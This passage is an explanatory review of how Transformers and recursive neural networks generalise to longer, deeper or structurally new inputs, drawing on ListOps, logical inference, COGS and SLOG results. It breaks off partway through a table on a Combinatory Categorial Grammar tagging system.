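# Why Transformers struggle with longer inputs and new syntactic structures, and what recursive neural networks offer instead

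## Nested expressions, Transformers and recursive networks: the background

Most current large language models are built on the Transformer, a type of neural network that processes all parts of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A recursive neural network combines neighbouring parts of the input, step by step along a tree, until a single representation of the whole remains. Researchers have tested both designs on tasks where the answer depends on how the parts of an expression nest inside one another, as in bracketed arithmetic or logical formulas. Transformers that learn such a task from short or shallow examples often fail on longer or deeper ones. Recursive networks have done much better on some of these tasks, but they need more computing resources to run, and researchers have not scaled them up as they have Transformers.

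Much of the evidence comes from two artificial tasks, ListOps and formal logical inference. Both have exact answers, so experimenters can make test examples as long or as deeply nested as they need and still know the right answer.

### A ListOps expression, worked by hand

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, give this example of a nested expression:

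`MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4)`

MAX and MIN return the largest and smallest of their arguments. SUM adds its arguments modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of the total, so every operation returns a single digit. MIN(9, 7) is 7. The middle list then becomes SUM(4, 5, 7), which returns 6 because the total is 16. The outer list becomes MAX(1, 3, 6, 4), and the answer is 6.

The inner operations have to come first because their results are arguments of the outer ones. SUM, for example, has no third number to add until MIN has returned one. There are exceptions, such as when the outer list contains a 9, which would make the answer 9 whatever the inner lists came to. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) excluded such cases from its version of the task by ensuring that an example of a given depth requires computation down to that depth.

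Operations on separate branches can run in parallel. In SUM(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)), an example from *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), both MINs can run first, returning 2 and 3. MAX then returns 7, and finally SUM returns 0, so the four operations take three rounds. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Transformer variant that follows the same procedure, removing one level of nesting with each pass through the network.

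In most work on ListOps, *length* is the number of tokens, the basic units of the input. If each operator, digit and closing bracket counts as one token, the first example has 13. *Nesting depth* is the number of operations along the longest chain from the outermost to the innermost. In this example the chain is MAX, SUM and MIN, so the depth is 3. The *number of arguments* is four for MAX, three for SUM and two for MIN.

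These quantities can change separately. Adding the digits 2, 0 and 1 to the outer list raises the length to 16 and gives MAX seven arguments, while the depth stays at 3. Replacing the 9 with MAX(9, 2) also raises the length to 16, but the depth becomes 4 and no operator has more than four arguments. The answer is still 6 in both cases. Researchers therefore distinguish between being right on inputs longer than any in training (length generalisation), on inputs with deeper nesting than any in training (depth generalisation), and on inputs where an operator takes more arguments than it ever did in training (argument generalisation).

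Papers define length and depth somewhat differently, which can make their figures hard to compare. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) measures length in operators rather than tokens. The original ListOps paper reports an average tree depth of 9.6, but that figure averages the depths of individual tokens in a binary tree that adds the items of each list one at a time, so even a flat list has considerable depth.

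Nangia and Bowman (2018) created ListOps to find out whether networks that choose their own trees learn to choose sensible ones. It has 90,000 training and 10,000 test examples, and a fourth operation, MED, which returns the median. The answer is always one of ten digits, in roughly equal proportions, so guessing gets about 10% right. Nangia and Bowman kept the operations easy so that the difficulty would lie in working out which numbers belong to which operator.

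Others have since changed the mix of examples. Csordás and colleagues trained on expressions of depth 1 to 5 and tested on depths 7 and 8, with at most 50 tokens per expression and five arguments per operator. A version in the Long Range Arena, a collection of tests with long inputs, allows up to 2,000 tokens per expression and ten arguments per operator. Ito and colleagues still use the task, and *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) tests several architectures on it.

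### How a Transformer processes an input

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The network first looks up a vector for each token, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. Training sets these numbers along with all the other weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors in proportion to these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

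softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. In the ListOps example, training might produce weights under which the vector at MIN takes in the vectors of 9 and 7 and little else. The original model runs eight such operations side by side in each layer, so one token can draw on different tokens for different purposes.

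The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. If attention has brought 9 and 7 together at the position of MIN, the network could then compute their minimum, 7. For a task like ListOps, a classifier at the end uses a final vector to pick one of the ten digits.

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens. Shuffling them would leave the scores the same, and nothing would mark which digits are inside SUM's brackets. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each token's vector to represent the token's position. They used sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. Encodings learned in training gave nearly identical results, but they preferred the waves because these "may allow" the model to handle sequences longer than those in training. They did not establish this, since their experiments covered translation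 and parsing rather than the kind of test described here.

The original Transformer's encoder, the part that processes the input, applies the same six layers to an expression of depth 3 as to one of depth 30. The design deliberately lets a layer compute all positions at the same time, which suits graphics processors and makes training fast. It also keeps the network's sequential depth, the number of computation steps that must happen one after another, from growing with the input.

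### Recurrent and recursive networks

A recurrent neural network processes tokens in order and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from one token to the next. At each step, a small learned function called a cell takes the current state and the next token's vector and returns a new state. The best-known version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses gates to control what the state keeps and drops. Because the network applies the same cell at every step, it takes as many steps as there are tokens.

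Nested lists require that single vector to store several partial results at once. When the network reaches the 9 in the first example, three lists are open, and the state has to hold the highest value so far for MAX (3), the running total for SUM (9), and the first number for MIN. Nangia and Bowman point out that the amount of information grows in proportion to depth, so a state of fixed size must eventually be too small. In a network that follows the tree, each node needs to hold only one partial list. Their results fit the argument, since a tree-structured LSTM with access to the correct trees reached 98.7% on ListOps, while an ordinary LSTM with a state eight times as wide reached 74.4%.

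A recursive neural network also uses one cell throughout, but the cell can combine any two neighbouring units, including units that are themselves the result of earlier combinations. The idea goes back to work by Pollack in 1990 and by Goller and Küchler in 1996. In the plainest version, which Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, used, the cell computes

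y = tanh(M[l; r] + b)

The vectors l and r represent the left and right child, each with n entries, and [l; r] is the two joined end to end. M is a learned n × 2n matrix, b is a learned vector, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The parent y also has n entries, so it can serve as a child in the next combination. The weights are the same at every node, as *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains, so a trained cell works on trees of any size. The survey also treats recurrent networks as a special case of recursive ones, in which the tree is a chain.

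*Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) illustrates the choice of tree with the expression 7 + 9 × 5 − 2. Each symbol stands for its vector, R is the recursive cell, and h₀ is the initial state of a recurrent network.

| Order of composition | Nested applications of R | Sequential depth |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | R(R(R(R(R(R(R(h₀, 7), +), 9), ×), 5), −), 2) | 7 |
| By arithmetic precedence | R(R(R(7, +), R(R(9, ×), 5)), R(−, 2)) | 4 |
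| By balanced tree | R(R(R(7, +), R(9, ×)), R(R(5, −), 2)) | 3 |

The depth is the largest number of cells that any one symbol passes through. In the second row, the 9 combines first with ×, then with 5, then with the unit 7 +, and finally with − 2, so the depth is four. The combinations of 7 with + and of − with 2 can happen in parallel with these steps, so they don't add to the depth.

The differences are small for seven symbols. Processing 1,000 tokens from left to right takes 1,000 steps, while a balanced tree takes ten because each round halves the number of units. The depth of a tree that follows the expression's structure depends on the expression.

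The balanced tree is the shallowest of the three, but it ignores the order of operations and joins 5 to − 2 before 5 has been multiplied. Left-to-right order has a similar problem because it combines 7 and 9 into one vector before reaching ×. With either order, the cell could still learn to produce the correct answer, 50. It could, for example, keep 7 + 9 unresolved inside its vector and finish the addition later, but this is harder to learn than applying an operation when its arguments are ready. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, found that an LSTM can learn to exploit tree structure if it has enough data, although it performed worse than the tree networks in every experiment.

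A recursive network also needs a tree, which the data sometimes include. Otherwise, the network has to infer a latent tree, and its only training signal is whether its final answers are right.

### The logical inference task

Bowman, Potts and Manning designed the second task in 2014. The network receives a pair of formulas and classifies the logical relation between them as one of seven types. The formulas combine six true-or-false variables with the operators *and*, *or* and *not*, and each pair uses at most four of the variables. The researchers find the correct relation by listing the truth-value assignments that make each formula true and comparing the two sets.

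| Relation | The two sets of assignments | Everyday analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The second contains the first and more | turtle, reptile |
| Reverse entailment | The first contains the second and more | reptile, turtle |
| Equivalence | Identical | couch, sofa |
| Alternation | No overlap; some assignments in neither | turtle, warthog |
| Negation | No overlap; every assignment in one or the other | able, unable |
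| Cover | Some overlap; every assignment in at least one | animal, non-turtle |
| Independence | None of the above | turtle, pet |

The formula *p₃* entails *(p₃ or p₂)*. Of the four possible assignments to the two variables, two make the first formula true, and three, including those two, make the second true. A harder pair is *not (not p₁ and not p₂)* and *(p₁ or p₂)*, which are equivalent. Brackets alone determine how far each *not* and *and* reaches, so a network that processes the nesting incorrectly will often get the relation between the formulas wrong.

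Bowman and colleagues sorted the pairs by the number of operators in the longer formula, up to 12. In 2014 they trained only on pairs with at most four. Their 2015 paper added a training set with at most six, and later work generally trains on pairs with up to six operators and tests on pairs with 7 to 12. The most common relation accounts for just over half of the pairs in the 2015 data, so an accuracy near 50% is no better than always giving that answer. In *Ordered Memory*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019) also tested systematic generalisation, the ability to apply known parts and rules in new combinations. They removed every formula with a certain pattern, such as *and* followed by a negation, from the training data and tested on those formulas.

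### Where the claim comes from

*Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), by Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, opens with the usual contrast between the two kinds of network. It says that Transformers perform and scale very well in general but "can often struggle in length generalization and systematicity in syntax-sensitive tasks", while recursive networks often excel at some of these tasks. It cites four works for the claim that Transformers struggle. *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (2018), by Tran, Bisazza and Monz, compared a Transformer with an LSTM, which is recurrent rather than recursive. On logical inference the two did about equally well when training covered all lengths, and the LSTM did better when training stopped at six operators. Of the four works, only the one by Shen and colleagues compared a Transformer with tree-structured networks. In their tests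 on 7 to 12 operators, the Transformer stayed near 50% while the tree-structured networks scored 86% or more. Csordás and colleagues found that standard Transformers fell short on deeper ListOps expressions, but a modified Transformer solved nearly all of them, so their paper is evidence against the standard design more than for recursive networks. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), by Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, concerns English sentences with one grammatical dependency inside another, and does not test recursive networks either.

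## Longer, deeper and wider inputs: what Transformers get wrong on nested expressions

An expression can go beyond a model's training data by having more tokens, more levels of nesting or more arguments per operator, and many experiments increase several of these at once. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained a Transformer on a million ListOps expressions with at most 100 tokens, six levels of nesting and five arguments per operator. They tested it on expressions that exceeded these limits. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

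| Test set | Tokens | Depth | Arguments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper | up to 100 | 8–10 | up to 5 | 63.24% |
| Longer | 200–300 | up to 20 | up to 5 | 19% |
| Longer | 500–600 | up to 20 | up to 5 | 11.15% |
| Longer | 900–1,000 | up to 20 | up to 5 | 10.1% |
| More arguments | 100–1,000 | up to 10 | 10 | 19.2% |
| More arguments | 100–1,000 | up to 10 | 15 | 15.75% |
| Long Range Arena | up to 2,000 | up to 10 | up to 10 | 10.35% |

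The "deeper" set is the only one that exceeds just one limit. Its expressions have two to four more levels than any in training, and the Transformer still got nearly two thirds right. That figure may overstate how well the model handles depth, since some deep expressions, such as a MAX list containing a 9, can be solved without processing every level.

The Transformer was much less accurate on the longer expressions, and by 900 tokens it did no better than chance. But these expressions could also have up to 20 levels of nesting, so the drop could come from length, depth or both. The sets with more arguments don't isolate the effect of argument count either, because they contain no short, shallow expressions with ten arguments. A recursive network trained on the same data scored over 99% on the longer sets, so they are solvable.

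On the logical inference task, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained on formulas with at most six operators. The Transformer's accuracy then fell steadily with each operator they added:

| Operators | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.65% | 82.34% | 73.27% | 67.45% | 57.41% | 52.29% |

At 12 operators, the model did about as well as always choosing the most common relation would have. The Transformer that Shen and colleagues tested in 2019 was already near 50% accuracy at seven operators, so where accuracy collapses depends a good deal on the details of the model and its training. Counting operators also mixes length with depth, since formulas with more operators are longer and usually more deeply nested.

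### Separating length from depth

Zhiyuan He tried to measure the two effects separately in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*. A small Transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had to evaluate Boolean expressions made of 0, 1, AND, OR and NOT. The expressions use postfix notation, in which an operator follows its arguments, so `01*1+` means (0 AND 1) OR 1, which equals 1. The model trained on expressions with at most five operators. The grid shows its accuracy by depth and by length, measured in operators. Guessing gets 50%.

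| Depth | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 66% | 67% | 80% | 67% | 74% | 70% | – |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 56% | 59% | 62% | 68% | 66% | 56% | 68% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 53% | 61% | 54% | 58% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 53% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Zhiyuan He summarised the grid with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.21 when depth was fixed, and the correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92 when length was fixed. The paper concludes that Transformers struggle far more with greater depth than with greater length.

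The grid supports this conclusion less than the averages suggest. The length correlations omit the column for five operators, where the sharpest drop begins. Including it changes the correlation at depth 4 from −0.31 to about −0.60, and at depth 5 from −0.18 to about −0.50. Each depth correlation also uses only three or four values, and so few points can easily fall close to a line.

A correlation also measures how steady a trend is, not how large it is. At depth 5, the model's score fell 41 percentage points when expressions went from five operators to seven. The largest drop from added depth at any fixed length was 29 points, between depths 4 and 7 at ten operators. In the grid, length mattered most just past the training limit. Beyond seven operators, extra length made little consistent difference, but deeper expressions remained harder than shallower ones of the same length.

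The training expressions had at most five operators, and an expression of depth 6 needs at least six, so every expression deeper than the training data is also longer. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of new depth. It does test longer expressions at the familiar depths of 4 and 5, where accuracy fell sharply. At depth 5, however, the added length also changes the expression's shape. Five operators can reach that depth only as a single chain, each inside the next. With a sixth operator at the same depth, the expression has to branch, and the model had seen branches only in shallower expressions.

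Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, avoided this by using strings of nested brackets whose length and depth they could set independently. Their models had about a million parameters and four layers. In one task, the model has to write out the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. For `([{}]())` the answer is `([{`. Removing the `()` near the end would shorten the string without changing its depth.

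Valle and Reid first trained models only on strings with 32 bracket pairs and a depth of 16. The models got 99.8% of new strings of this kind right, but only 34.9% when the number of pairs changed and none when the depth changed. These scores alone don't show that a new depth is harder for the models than a new number of pairs, because the correct answer in this task has as many brackets as the string has levels. Every correct answer in training was therefore 16 brackets long, and a model that always writes 16 brackets will be wrong at every other depth, even if it follows the nesting perfectly.

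A second experiment largely answers this objection. Valle and Reid kept all strings at 32 pairs and trained models on a range of depths, leaving some out for testing. When the missing depths lay among the training depths, average accuracies were between 80.5% and 98.5%. Accuracy was only 50.9% when the missing depths were deeper than any in training, and 39.6% when they were shallower. Shallower strings don't need more levels of processing, so the difficulty of deeper nesting can't be the whole explanation. The models also did badly because the test strings were outside the training range.

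Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, found that a two-layer Transformer handled very long sequences but failed on shallow nesting. The task was to judge whether a sequence is a legal arithmetic expression, such as id + id × id, where "id" stands for any number or variable. The model was trained on sequences of up to 12 tokens, most of them without nested brackets. It then classified flat sequences of 1,000 tokens correctly every time, but misclassified the five-token expression `((id))` every time.

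Length is easier to handle in this task than in ListOps. In a flat legal expression, ids and operators alternate, so a model can check most of it by comparing neighbouring tokens. The result still shows that a model can be accurate on inputs 80 times longer than its training data without having learned to handle nesting. `((id))` was well within the training length, so the model failed because the training data rarely contained nested brackets.

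Wei then changed the training data so that roughly 30% of the examples had two to four levels of nesting. The new model handled pure nesting down to depth 7, but its accuracy on long sequences fell to about 74.5% at 100 tokens, 82% at 500 and 75% at 1,000, on a test where guessing gets 50%. Wei found the same trade-off in a cellular automaton, a very different network in which each cell of a grid responds only to its neighbours. Wei therefore attributes the trade-off more to how both networks were trained than to the Transformer's design.

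### More arguments per operator

Pert and colleagues varied depth and the number of arguments separately in ListOps. They trained on a million expressions with 5 to 40 tokens, at most three levels of nesting and at most nine arguments per operator. They tested three versions of the Transformer, one with the original sine and cosine positional encoding, one with no positional encoding, and one with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores more for tokens that are further apart. The table gives mean accuracy over several ranges of length, and the column headings give the maximum depth and number of arguments in each test set.

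| Positional encoding | Depth 3, 9 arguments | Depth 3, 14 arguments | Depth 5, 9 arguments | Depth 5, 14 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 68.2% | 63.3% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| None | 37.3% | 37.6% | 29.9% | 32.5% |
| Sine and cosine | 35.9% | 25.5% | 21.5% | 22.9% |

The column for depth 3 and nine arguments covers expressions of up to 80 tokens and the others go up to 200, so the fairest comparisons are among the last three columns. With a limit of 14 arguments, allowing two more levels of nesting lowered the ALiBi model's score by about 22 points. All three models did slightly better when the limit was five levels and five more arguments were allowed, probably because an expression of a given length can be flatter when its lists can be longer. The figures also understate the effect of extra arguments, because a test set with a limit of 14 can include many operators with nine or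 fewer.

Deeper nesting was hard for every model in this comparison. With a limit of 14 arguments, the most accurate model at depth 3, a recursive network, fell from 79.1% to 51.6% accuracy when the depth limit rose to 5.

Length alone also caused failures. On expressions of roughly 60 to 80 tokens that stayed within the training limits for depth and arguments, the ALiBi model got 55.1% right, the model without positional encoding 32.1%, and the one that encoded positions with sine and cosine waves 9.8%, which is chance. The choice of encoding mattered much less when expressions were both deeper and longer. On expressions with five levels of nesting, nine arguments and more than 100 tokens, the ALiBi model got 22.8% right and the model without positional encoding 22.7%.

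Valle and Reid's other bracket task tests width by asking models to find the largest group of neighbouring empty pairs. Models trained on groups of exactly eight, in strings of 32 pairs, scored 62.6% when the string length changed and 0% when the group size changed. Here too the answer gets longer as the tested quantity grows, so the models could have scored zero because they learned a fixed answer length. Models trained on a range of group sizes averaged 23.9% on groups larger than they had seen, but results varied widely between training runs.

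### When every intermediate result has to be right

Most ListOps experiments check only the final digit. For *The Confidence Shortcut*, Dueun Kim and Albert No trained an eight-layer model to give the result of every operation. For SUM(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)), it has to produce 2, 7, 3 and 0. The model is a masked diffusion model, a Transformer that learns to fill in hidden tokens. It can therefore produce its answer in any order, whereas most language models generate text from left to right.

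The training set had 200,000 expressions with one to five levels of nesting. The model got 99.6% of expressions entirely right at depth 5, 33.0% at depth 6 and 1.3% at depth 7. This measure is strict because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each operation right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 35% of ten-operation expressions entirely right. So the scores can't be compared directly with accuracies on the final digit alone.

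Kim and No also made the model finish all the innermost operations before moving outwards. When it reaches an outer operation, it already has its own results for the inner ones, and if these are right, only one simple calculation remains. The score at depth 6 stayed at 33.0%, and at depth 7 it was 1.7%, so working in the wrong order wasn't the main obstacle. The model may have had trouble matching results to operations in deeper expressions. Or it may have had trouble with positions, since it learns a separate vector for each one. Deeper expressions tend to be longer, so their later positions may have had little training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

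Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly have failed just as abruptly. Ito and colleagues trained them on nested tasks of depth 1 and 2, and accuracy was already close to chance at depth 3.

### Whether larger models do better

Zhiyuan He compared models with four to eight layers on expressions of up to depth 10. At every depth, their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. The comparison covers a narrow range of small models, and the paper's main experiments used only 9,000 training examples per task, so it is weak evidence of how a much larger model with much more data would perform.

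In other experiments with small models, Wei trained four Transformers on the arithmetic grammar, and all of them were perfect on sequences of the training length. The three smaller ones, with up to 58,401 parameters, were close to chance on flat sequences of 50 tokens. Only the largest, with 165,953 parameters, remained perfect at 1,000 tokens. Yet it rejected `((id))`, so the extra size helped with length but not with depth.

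*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions that require a model to chain several facts together. Ordinary Transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers often did better than a four-layer one on questions like those in their training data, but still failed on questions with longer chains.

### What the models learn instead of recursion

Accuracy figures show where a model fails, but not what procedure it followed. In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) worked out some of these procedures for small Transformers trained on examples of recursive functions.

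One function adds 1 to a binary number recursively, starting with the last digit. If that digit is 0, the function changes it to 1 and stops. If it is 1, the function changes it to 0 and applies the same rule to the digits before it. Adding 1 to 1011 changes the last two digits to 0 and the second to 1, which gives 1100. The depth of the recursion depends on how many 1s the number ends with.

A model with two layers in its encoder and two in its decoder, which writes the answer, learned the task almost perfectly. To find out how, the researchers changed digits the model had already written and swapped positional encodings partway through an answer, then watched what it wrote next. Changing the digits often had little effect, but swapping the encodings could make the model start a new part of the answer or stop early.

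They reconstructed the procedure from this. The model works out the length of the answer and where the unchanged part of the number ends. It copies that part, writes a 1, and then writes 0s until the answer reaches the right length. For 1011, it copies the first 1, then writes another 1 and then two 0s.

This procedure involves no recursion and gives the right answer for any number that has a 0 to change. A number such as 1111 has none, and its successor, 10000, needs an extra digit. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on such numbers, and it got every one wrong. In one training setup, 91% of the wrong answers were missing a single 0. Their largest training set contains the numbers from 1 to 131,072, and only 17 of these consist entirely of 1s, so failing on them adds almost nothing to the training loss.

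Models trained on the digits in reverse order learned a different rule. They wrote 0s up to a certain position, then a 1, and then copied the rest of the number. The 1 in the answer acted as the signal to start copying. When the researchers replaced an earlier 0 with a 1, the model began copying too soon and copied the remaining digits correctly in about 93% of cases.

Adding more copies of the difficult numbers to the training data improved the results considerably and did little harm elsewhere. But the researchers knew which numbers to add only because they had worked out the model's procedure, which would be much harder to do for a more complicated task or a larger model.

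Their other function lists the values stored in a tree. One such tree has *a* at the top, *c* on its left and *t* on its right. The input gives each node's value before the contents of its two branches, so the values appear in the order *a*, *c*, *t*. A preorder traversal keeps this order. An inorder traversal lists the left branch first, then the node, then the right branch, which gives *c*, *a*, *t*.

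Zhang and colleagues trained models on 20,000 trees of depth 5 and 6 and tested them on different trees of the same depths. The models could produce preorder traversals of the new trees, which only requires copying the values from left to right. They attended mainly to the values and ignored the brackets. They failed completely on inorder traversals, where the model has to list a node's entire left branch, however large, before the node's own value. Similarly, a model solving ListOps has to evaluate the inner expressions before it can apply the outer operator.

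The researchers also asked a model to carry out only a fixed number of steps of the traversal. For inorder traversal, the model learned to find the part of the tree it needed by skipping a fixed number of opening brackets. More layers and attention heads allowed it to handle more complex trees, which the researchers explain by different heads specialising in brackets at different depths. Because such a model has no general method for keeping count of the brackets, they expect its accuracy to fall as trees become deeper.

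## New sentence structures: tests of structural generalisation in language

ListOps and the logical formulas use the same few operators at every level. English has many more kinds of structure, so a sentence can be new to a model without being longer or more deeply nested than the training sentences, for example when a familiar phrase appears in a new position.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a property of human language they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain this, because a network could learn one sentence without the other. A system that uses rules to build meanings from parts can understand both sentences once it can understand either.

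Researchers test generalisation by leaving certain combinations out of the training data. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. Lexical generalisation requires a model to handle a known word in a known structure where it hasn't seen that word before. "The dog ran" would be a test of this if the training data included "Emma saw the dog" and "The cat ran". Structural generalisation requires a model to handle a new structure. For example, the training data might include "Emma saw the dog that Max held" but never have a clause like "that Max held" after a subject. "The dog that Max saw ran" would then have a new structure.

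### SCAN and COGS

SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018) pairs commands with sequences of actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. One version trains models on short action sequences and tests them on longer ones, which remains hard for fairly recent language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on this version. After ordinary training on correct answers, the models got 11.9% and 18.4% of the longer sequences right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its complete answer, raised the best scores to 23.4% and 22.7%.

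Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved from commands to a small fragment of English. The model has to translate a sentence into a logical form, a formula that represents who did what to whom. For "The cake on the table burned", the formula joins four terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_1)` | x_1 is the cake |
| `*table(x_4)` | x_4 is the table |
| `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` | the cake is on the table |
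| `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` | x_5 is a burning, and the cake is the thing that burned |

Each variable's number is the position of a word, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". In the training data, phrases like "on the table" appear only after objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table".

COGS has 21 types of test sentence. Eighteen are lexical, such as using a name as a subject when it appeared in training only as an isolated word. The three structural types are a prepositional phrase attached to the subject, deeper nesting of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle in the box on the floor"), and deeper nesting of clauses ("Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted"). Training sentences have at most 2 levels of nesting, while test sentences for the two nesting types have 3 to 12.

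Because most of the types are lexical, a model can score 86% without getting a single structural example right. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collects earlier results that come close to this. One group raised a Transformer's overall accuracy from 35% to 81% by changing its positional encoding and training it for longer, but the model still scored 0% on all three structural types. The best model in the collection reached 25% on nested clauses and 35% on nested prepositional phrases, but 0% on modified subjects. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary models stayed near zero on new structures even when they had to predict a sentence's syntax instead of its meaning.

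Fu and Liu's two language models scored between 81% and 84% on COGS, whichever way they were trained. We can't tell from these overall scores whether the models handled any new structures.

### SLOG and its seventeen kinds of new structure

Li and colleagues built SLOG to test structure alone. They kept the three structural types from COGS, with slightly different nesting depths, and added 14 more, each with 1,000 test sentences. The new types include relative clauses in new positions, questions with verbs that appear only in statements in the training data, and centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The reader has to keep "the cat" in mind through the clause about the dog until reaching the verb "held".

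The 32,755 training examples contain simpler versions of all these structures, including relative clauses on objects, questions such as "What did Emma see?", and nesting up to two levels deep or exactly four. The nesting tests use sentences with three levels or with 5 to 12.

Li and colleagues tested a small Transformer trained from scratch, Google's T5, and the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. T5 and LLaMA had learned from large amounts of text before training on SLOG. All three models got more than 99% of new sentences with familiar structures right. On the new structures, the small Transformer scored 27.1% overall, T5 40.6% and LLaMA 40.1%. The scoring ignores the order of the terms in the formula and the numbering of the variables.

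The Transformer trained from scratch, T5 and LLaMA all scored 0.0% on centre embedding at depths 5 to 12. These sentences often require answers longer than any in the training data, so Li and colleagues separated the examples by answer length. When answers exceeded the training maximum of 229 tokens, the models failed on every kind of deeper nesting. When answers were within that limit, LLaMA got 46% of deeper prepositional phrases and 40.2% of deeper clauses right, but still no centre embeddings. Length therefore explains part of the failure on prepositional phrases and clauses, but not the failure on centre embedding. The Transformer trained from scratch failed even at depth 3, which was missing from the training data but lies between two depths that were included. T5 got 64.1% of these sentences right and LLaMA 50.7%.

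Nesting isn't the only difficulty. The models also did badly when a phrase separated a verb from the noun that belongs with it. In "A cat on the mat froze", they often made the mat the subject of "froze". Li and colleagues compared four positions for the modified noun:

| Example | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
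| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

None of these sentences is long or deeply nested. Accuracy is lowest on the last two, where "on the mat" comes between a verb and one of its nouns. In the second, the models tended to attach "on the mat" to the fish, the noun directly after the verb, as in the training sentences.

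The pretraining text for T5 and LLaMA may have included some of these structures, so the models' successes are hard to interpret. Centre embedding beyond three levels is very rare in real text, so their failure there is easier to explain as a failure to extend a rule. Extra training on syntax helps a little. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) first trained T5 to perform artificial syntactic transformations. On a version of SLOG with simpler formulas, this improved accuracy on deep centre embedding by 8 or 14 percentage points, depending on the method.

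Larger models also have trouble with centre embedding when they only need to answer questions about a sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions about plausible sentences fell from 44.5% at the lowest level of complexity to 18.0% at level 6. When Claude reasoned before answering, its score at level 6 rose to 58.8%. So the models of 2025 could recover much, but not all, of the structure by working through it.

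### Neural taggers with symbolic grammars

In Li and colleagues' experiments, AM-Parser (Groschwitz et al., 2018) scored 70.8% on SLOG, well above the Transformers. Its neural network tags each word with a small graph that represents the word's meaning. The graph for "cooked", for example, has open slots for the person cooking and the thing cooked. The network also predicts a tree of links that shows which words fill which slots, and fixed rules then combine the graphs along this tree. The network therefore doesn't have to generate the formula itself, and the rules work the same way at any depth.

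*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) kept this division of labour but took its tags from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), in which a tag specifies what a word combines with and on which side. NP stands for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A verb like "slept" has the tag `S\NP`, which means it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left. "Chased" has the tag `(S\NP)/NP`, so it first takes a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left.

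For "The dog chased the cat beside a car", the system first drops the articles. It tags the remaining words and combines neighbours as follows:

| Left part | Right part | Result | Relation |
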